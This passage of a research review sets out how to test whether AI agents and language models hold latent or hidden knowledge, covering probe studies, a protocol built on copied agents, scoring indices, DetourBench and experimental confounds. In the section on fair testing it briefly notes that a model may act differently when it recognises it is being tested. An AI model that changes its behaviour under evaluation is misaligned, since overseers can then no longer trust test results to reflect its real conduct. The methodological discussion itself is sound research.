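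For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Pairing each of the two correct answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) with each of the four wrong ones made eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

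Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. But the researchers had added that answer to the list the probe ranked, so the test measured something closer to recognition than recall.

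In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied newer models without probes. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that led up to it. They counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts. They could not recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first, or 11–12% with reasoning. Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact, but all four tests to count as knowing it. The Wikipedia text may also have helped the models guess.

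The reversed questions are relevant to Lampinen and colleagues' finding that models often cannot use a stored fact to answer a new question. GPT-5 recalled fewer facts when the question was reversed (74%, against 82.9%), but reasoning reduced this difference from 9 points to 2. Models also did about as well or better on reversed questions when they could choose from a list, so their difficulty seems to be mainly in retrieving the answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) also found that reasoning helps models recall facts they otherwise almost never produce. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to give a wrong final answer.

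### What probes and reports can miss

Knowledge that a model's answers don't show may still be present in its output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered yes every time, although half did not. An internal probe scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time. The model's own score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for the valid conclusion 89% of the time.

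The model therefore always favoured "yes", but more strongly for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its activations. The probe also scored 82% without seeing the premises, so some of the invalid conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves.

Villuri and colleagues removed such clues in a navigation task. The model received a list of moves and a proposed final position, and had to classify the position as right or wrong. For paths of two or three steps, the probe scored 70% and the model's own answers scored 59%, so the probe found some knowledge that the answers did not show. For longer paths, both were close to chance.

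A probe may also pick up how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations did about as well as probes that read the model's own. Among questions that one model got right and the other wrong, the model's own activations gave a modest advantage on factual questions and none in mathematics. But difficulty cannot explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because its probe compared answers to the same question.

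Asking a model can be more or less accurate than probing it. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, probes were more accurate than the models' reports in four of five comparisons. In Okcu's grid, the reports about walls were more accurate than the probes. But the model answers questions in a separate run, where it may work out something it never used when it chose its move.

Written reasoning can also be misleading about when a model decided. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions in which the model stated its choice during its reasoning. In all but one, the model's preferred move had already settled, typically about 500 tokens before it said so. Text written after the preference settled could still matter, since an added sentence could change the move.

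## How to design and score such a test

An experimenter can use nine kinds of test to look for hidden knowledge in a machine. The tests differ in what changes, what the subject experiences beforehand, and which other explanations could account for a pass.

| Test | What changes | What the subject has experienced | What researchers score | Which learner passes | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
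| Maze explored without food | food appears in a box | the maze, without food | errors after the first meal, or the first turn | successor and model-based | leaving the maze or a dead end was a reward |
| Known facts, new question or goal | the question or goal | other questions about the facts, or other goals in the maze | answers or arrivals | one that can use stored experience for a new purpose | word associations, or finding the goal by searching |
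| Blocked path or new shortcut | a path closes or opens | the old routes | the path chosen | blocked path: model-based; shortcut: one with a map or heading | walking towards a light, or a turning habit |
| Maze described in writing | a reward, link or door in the text | reading the description | the answer | any that can reason over what it has just read | guessing between two rooms |
| Outcome devaluation | the worth of the outcome | earning the outcome, then finding it worthless | responses while no outcome arrives | successor and model-based | illness or an instruction suppresses the response directly |
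| Dead Sea salt | a bodily need | a lever followed by disgusting salt | the first approach to the lever | one that works out worth from current need | an inborn reaction to the expected taste, without planning |
| Change at the end of a known route | a reward or a link | the whole route, then only its end | choices made further back | new reward: usually successor and model-based; new link: model-based | replay of remembered steps before the test |
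| AutumnBench | the goal, the view or a rule | exploration, knowing the type of test to come | the answer, or reaching a target pattern | one that has learned the rules | lucky guesses, or learning during the test |
| Activations compared with moves | nothing | reading the grid before each move | how far each move falls short of the best one | one that acts on what it represents | errors in the decoded beliefs or inferred values |

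### A protocol for a machine

Suppose the subject is an agent that moves through a building. Five doors lead out of the entrance hall, and one of them is the way to a room where a reward will later appear. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Train an agent to move around in other buildings, save it, and make three identical copies.
2. Give the copies equal amounts of further training. The exposed copy explores the test building without reward. The unexposed copy spends the same number of steps in other buildings, also without reward. The always-rewarded copy trains in the test building with the reward in place from the start.
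3. Run component checks to find out whether the agent has each skill the test needs.
4. Put each copy directly into the reward room several times, so that it finds the reward without walking there.
5. Freeze the copies' parameters, return them to the hall, and record which door each one chooses. No reward arrives during this test.
6. Repeat everything with new layouts, new room names and the reward behind different doors.
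7. Repeat it again with copies that have first had much longer training on a route to some other room.

Artificial agents have a big advantage over rats and people as test subjects because they can be copied exactly. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a clinician can compare a patient only with other people or with the patient's own past, whereas an experimenter can keep an earlier version of a machine and test it again. If the experiment measures learning, the copies must also have the same stored experience and the same running statistics that the training procedure uses. Even identical copies will sometimes act differently because they choose partly at random, so the experimenter has to compare many runs.

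The unexposed copy needs as much training as the exposed copy, because practice alone can improve an agent. The two copies should also differ as little as possible. For example, the unexposed copy could explore a building that looks the same but whose doors lead somewhere new in every episode. It would then see as many rooms and corridors but have no lasting layout to learn.

The always-rewarded copy shows how well this kind of agent does after training with rewards on the tested route. If it fails too, the building is probably too hard for the agent, and we can conclude little about latent learning from the exposed copy's failure.

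The component checks for this agent would test whether it can tell the five doors apart, recognise the reward room and follow a practised route. A language model should be able to state each link separately, and to pick the right door when its context includes a full description of the building. These checks are best done on copies that will not take the main test, since a question about the route could help the model put the links together. If an agent fails a check, the experimenter should draw no conclusion from the main test.

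The experimenter has to decide whether the test will measure in-context or in-weights knowledge. A test of in-weights knowledge in a language model must start in a new conversation with no notes from the exploration.

Step 7 is included because Adams's rats stopped responding to devaluation after long training. If only the copies with long training go through the wrong door, and they still pass the component checks, habit is a plausible explanation.

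### First choices and learning speed

Many studies measure how quickly the exposed subject learns once rewards begin. This is easier than scoring first choices, but it mixes what the subject already knew with how fast it learns. Suppose two copies of an agent both start by choosing the right door 20% of the time, which is chance with five doors. After ten rewarded trials, one has reached 70% and the other 50%. The faster copy may have become better at telling doors apart while it explored, without learning where they lead.

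Past training can also change how fast a model learns something new. Schulz and Scheuber report an experiment in which Schulz trained 16 pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The copies in each pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. An experimenter who measured only learning speed might have concluded that it already knew something about the new task.

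An experimenter can observe a rat's first choice only once, because the rat has then seen the result, but can restart a frozen agent from the same saved state hundreds of times. The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as a choice, such as passing through a door, and how much a language model may reason before making one.

### An index and its limits

The three copies' scores can be combined into an index of latent learning:

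index = (exposed − unexposed) / (always rewarded − unexposed).

Suppose the exposed copy chooses the right door 65% of the time, the unexposed copy 20% and the always-rewarded copy 80%. The index is (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 45/60 = 0.75, so exploring without reward gave the agent three quarters of the benefit of training with reward. This index is an illustration, not an established measure.

The index becomes useless when the unexposed and always-rewarded copies score about the same, because the denominator is then small. If the unexposed copy scores 76% and the always-rewarded copy 80%, an exposed score of 78% gives an index of 0.5, and a score of 82% gives 1.5. In the original example, the same four-point gain would have raised the index by only 0.07. If the always-rewarded copy does worse than the unexposed one, the index changes sign. The experimenter should always report the three scores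 alongside the index, and should leave the index out when the two control scores are close.

The unexposed score also has to be compared with chance. With five doors and the reward behind each equally often, an unexposed copy should be right about 20% of the time. If it scores 40%, it is getting the answer from some cue in the building, perhaps a glimpse of the reward room through a doorway. Subtracting the unexposed score removes some of this advantage, but it is better to find the cue and remove it. A score far below chance is also evidence of learning, because an agent that reliably avoids the right door has learned something about it. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning in two-option memory tests to detect people who are underperforming on purpose, since it is hard to be wrong that often without knowing the answers.

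The index also needs a margin of error. If the three scores come from separate training runs and have standard errors e (exposed), u (unexposed) and r (always rewarded), the standard error of an index I is approximately

√(e² + I²·r² + (1 − I)²·u²) / (always rewarded − unexposed).

With standard errors of 5 points each, the index of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.96. That is enough to show that the agent learned something from exploring, but not whether it gained half the benefit of reward or nearly all of it.

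These standard errors must reflect differences between training runs. Testing one trained network a thousand times shows how reliable that network is, but not whether another network with the same training would have learned the layout. Lampinen and colleagues based their margins of error on four training runs in the codebook and reversal tests and on three for the maze agents trained by reinforcement learning. For the agents that learned by imitation, the margins reflect only the number of test episodes. Warrier and colleagues, who were limited to one attempt per model at each AutumnBench problem, found that the wording of the prompt affected the scores, and they recommend that later studies use several wordings and report the spread.

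An average over several kinds of test can hide the most useful result. Suppose an agent has an index of 0.75 after unrewarded exploration, 0.80 after a change of reward and 0.10 after a change of links. One would expect these scores from a successor learner, but their average of 0.55 suggests only a mediocre agent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly divides intelligence into cognitive abilities, based on research on people. It warns that some of these may not matter for machines, and that machines probably have abilities that people lack.

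### Scoring a whole route

A first choice is either right or wrong, so it doesn't show how well the agent knows the rest of the way. *DetourBench* (2026), published in November, scores whole routes against an exact minimum. Its tasks are searches through records and documents rather than mazes. Opening one record reveals others, and the agent has to see the right evidence before it can finish. A program tries every possible sequence to find the smallest number of steps, L, that completes the task. If the agent succeeds in C steps, then

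attainment = L / C.

For an agent that stops early, the program works out the smallest number of steps still needed, R. This gives two more measures:

progress = 1 − R/L

detour = (C + R − L) / L.

In one task, where L is 20, DeepSeek's model gave up after 25 steps, when it needed one more. Its progress was 0.95 and its detour was (25 + 1 − 20) / 20 = 0.30. An ordinary benchmark would give it zero, the same score as an agent that had found none of the evidence. An irreversible wrong decision leaves no remaining distance to measure, so this benchmark counts such cases separately.

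Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each.

| Model | Success rate (%) | Average attainment when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0 | 0.890 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0 | 0.861 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.3 | 0.803 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 60.0 | 0.806 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.7 | 0.836 |

GLM had the lowest success rate but took more direct routes than DeepSeek or Qwen when it succeeded. The same was true on the 13 tasks that all five models could solve, so GLM wasn't just succeeding on easier tasks. On eight tasks every model succeeded every time, but their average attainment differed by 0.07 to 0.19, depending on the task. However, the researchers had kept tasks partly because they separated the models, so such differences may be less common elsewhere.

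The minimum assumes that the agent already knows where everything is. It is a fairer standard after an exposure phase in which the agent can learn the layout, because a new agent has to open some records just to find out what they contain. An agent in *DetourBench* can return to any record it has found without penalty, but in a maze the experimenter would also have to count the steps spent walking back.

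### Passing for the wrong reason

In 1904, a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, and a board of experts concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been watching for small changes in expression that showed him when to stop tapping. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* uses this case to argue that AI researchers should do more to test other explanations for a machine's success.

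The wording of a prompt can help a language model in much the same way. *DetourBench* also tested four models on finding the right version of a legal provision. A view that shows the provisions in force on a given date was always available, but a sentence mentioning it appeared in only half of the attempts. Without that sentence, the models' use of the view fell by 63 percentage points and their success rate by 41. A maze prompt that points out a new door could have just as large an effect, so the experimenter should try the test without each helpful sentence.

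A published experiment may also be in the model's training text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, score the answers, and adjust their own answers to reach a given score. The study did not cover maze experiments, but Tolman's are in many textbooks, so a model might have memorized which path the rats took in the best-known versions.

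The obvious remedy is to use new names and layouts. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities* describes letter puzzles in which the solver must work out, for example, how "pqrs" should change if "abc" becomes "abd". When researchers shuffled the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but GPT models did substantially worse. Those were older models, and newer ones may do better.

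New names do not help if the model is continuing a familiar kind of story. In a 2025 study that Schulz and Scheuber examine, GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It scored in the low range when it was given only the questions and in the high range when it was first given an account of a traumatic event. Adding a relaxation text after the account lowered the score partway. GPT-4 might have been in something like an anxious state, or it might have given the answers that usually follow such a story.

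Schulz and Scheuber propose using forecasts to check whether an experiment can separate these explanations. The experimenter shows the same text to at least two other models and tells them what the study will measure. These models should come from other developers, because a copy of the tested model might match it simply by having the same parameters. Each model predicts the result twice, once for a person who has read the text and once for a language model. The experimenter repeats this with several wordings and decides in advance how close a prediction must be to count as a match.

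For the anxiety study, three models from other developers correctly predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall in GPT-4's scores. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had an anxiety-like state, because the scores would have been the same with or without one. In new runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. Schulz and Scheuber treat this as a reason to look inside the model, not as evidence of such a state.

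A forecast needs a text that the other models can read, so it does not work for something a model has learned through training. For this case, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, reading about the training is enough to produce the behavior. If it behaves differently, training had an effect that reading about it did not. The experimenter must first show that the told copy can use such a description in some other task, since a small model may be unable to use any description.

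These remedies matter less when a test's correct answer is arbitrary, because knowledge of the psychological literature can't supply it. Many texts describe habits, so a model from another developer could easily predict that an agent will keep responding after long training. It could not predict which of five doors is the right one in a building drawn at random. A told copy that picks the right door after reading a description of the building has passed a component check. Its success does not cast doubt on the exposed copy, which had no description to read.

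Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies, most of which described machines in psychiatric or emotional terms. Thirty-six compared the machine with an identical copy or used another control. But no study of a machine trained on text tested whether the result could come from that text, either with a forecast or a told copy or in any other way. In 13 studies, the data supported an alternative explanation, usually because a description or instruction produced at least part of the effect by itself. Three studies compared rival theories of a human condition, and none was conclusive.

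Two language models coded the studies for the audit and agreed on the main classification of 41 of the 43, but no person checked their work. The audit covers a different field from latent learning, so it can't be used to estimate how many maze results would hold up. It shows that researchers often copy the model they are testing, which is easy, but rarely check what text it was trained on.

### Failing for the wrong reason

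A test can also miss knowledge that the subject has. Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or using different materials for each so that the task is equivalent.

Computer vision provides an example of each. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network call a picture of a cat a dog. When researchers passed the pictures through a simulated human retina before the networks processed them, the changes needed to fool the networks were large enough to make the cat look like a dog to people too. In another case, networks labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels tended to choose the same ones as the networks.

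The third example concerns recognising objects from small patches of a picture. People can recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets any smaller. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When researchers chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

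An agent in a maze may similarly fail because it cannot see the landmarks well, rather than because it hasn't learned where they are. A language model may misread a grid of characters but plan well from a list of links. The always-rewarded copy helps tell these causes apart, since it has the same senses as the exposed one. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites a finding by Hu and Frank that extra task demands can hide what a model can do. In the building test, such a demand might be an unusual answer format or a long list of rules.

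*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that people in experiments often get instructions and practice trials, while language models have to answer without any practice. In a navigation test, people and models could both practise in a separate building first, so that they learn the controls but not the layout of the test building.

The subject also needs a reason to act. Firestone points out that researchers reward rodents with water or drugs, children with stickers and adults with money, because the same reward would not motivate all of them. An agent trained by reinforcement needs a test reward that it has already learned to pursue. A language model needs to be told the goal clearly, but only after it has finished exploring. A model may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

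Human scores can be misleading too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* criticises researchers for scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias it calls "anthropofabulation". AutumnBench's human score, for example, came from the more successful participants. In a latent learning test, people should explore the same building as the agent for the same number of steps, and researchers should report the human average as well as the best scores.

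### Whether behaviour can establish a mechanism

Some researchers, including Warrier and colleagues, prefer to judge an agent only by what it does. Behaviour can even reveal how a subject solves a task if the experimenter changes the right condition. Pfungst, for example, didn't need to examine Clever Hans's brain to discover how the horse answered questions.

But a control experiment can only rule out an alternative explanation that someone has thought of. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities* describes a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down. The babies usually reached for the helper. The researchers ran several controls and concluded that babies prefer those who help others. Five years later, another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. They ran new experiments and found that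 babies tended to choose the puppet from whichever scene included the bouncing. The original study's first author disputed this, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Machines, too, can reach correct answers in unintended ways. The same essay reports that when models solved abstract puzzles correctly, about 70% of the rules they gave were the intended ones, compared with about 90% for people. The models may not have used the rules they stated, but counting correct answers alone would not have shown this difference between models and people.

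Schulz and Scheuber argue that behaviour is often not enough to decide between explanations, and their main example is learned helplessness. Dogs that had received shocks they could not stop later failed to escape shocks they could have stopped. One theory was that the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Another was that passivity is the normal response to long shocks, and that animals learn to suppress it when they can stop the shocks. For decades, both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

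A 2005 experiment by Amat and colleagues distinguished between the two theories. They silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were turning a wheel to stop shocks. The rats still learned to turn the wheel, but in a new escape task the next day, they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. Having control had not protected them, which supported the second theory.

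Several kinds of learner can make the same choices in devaluation and two-step tasks, as Akam and colleagues showed with habits that look like planning. Reading a model's activations does not identify the kind of learner either, since a probe can find information that the model never uses. The experimenter has to change something inside the network and see whether its choices change in a way that only one of the competing theories predicts. They should also test the network's unrelated skills afterwards, in case the change simply damaged it.

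Even a successful experiment of this kind shows only that a mechanism is sufficient in that machine, not that it is necessary. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction. Researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, but Funke and colleagues found that feedback might not be necessary. Similarly, an agent that finds the right door by looking ahead through a stored map would show that planning can solve the task, but a rat might solve it some other way.

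Behaviour alone can rule out mechanisms more easily than it can identify the one an agent uses. If a copy of the agent that has explored the layout reliably picks the right door before any rewarded journey, while an unexposed copy stays at chance, the first copy must have stored something about the layout while exploring, which is enough to establish latent learning. To claim that the agent also plans with a map, the experimenter would need tests that agents relying on successor representations or replay should fail, or evidence from inside the network.
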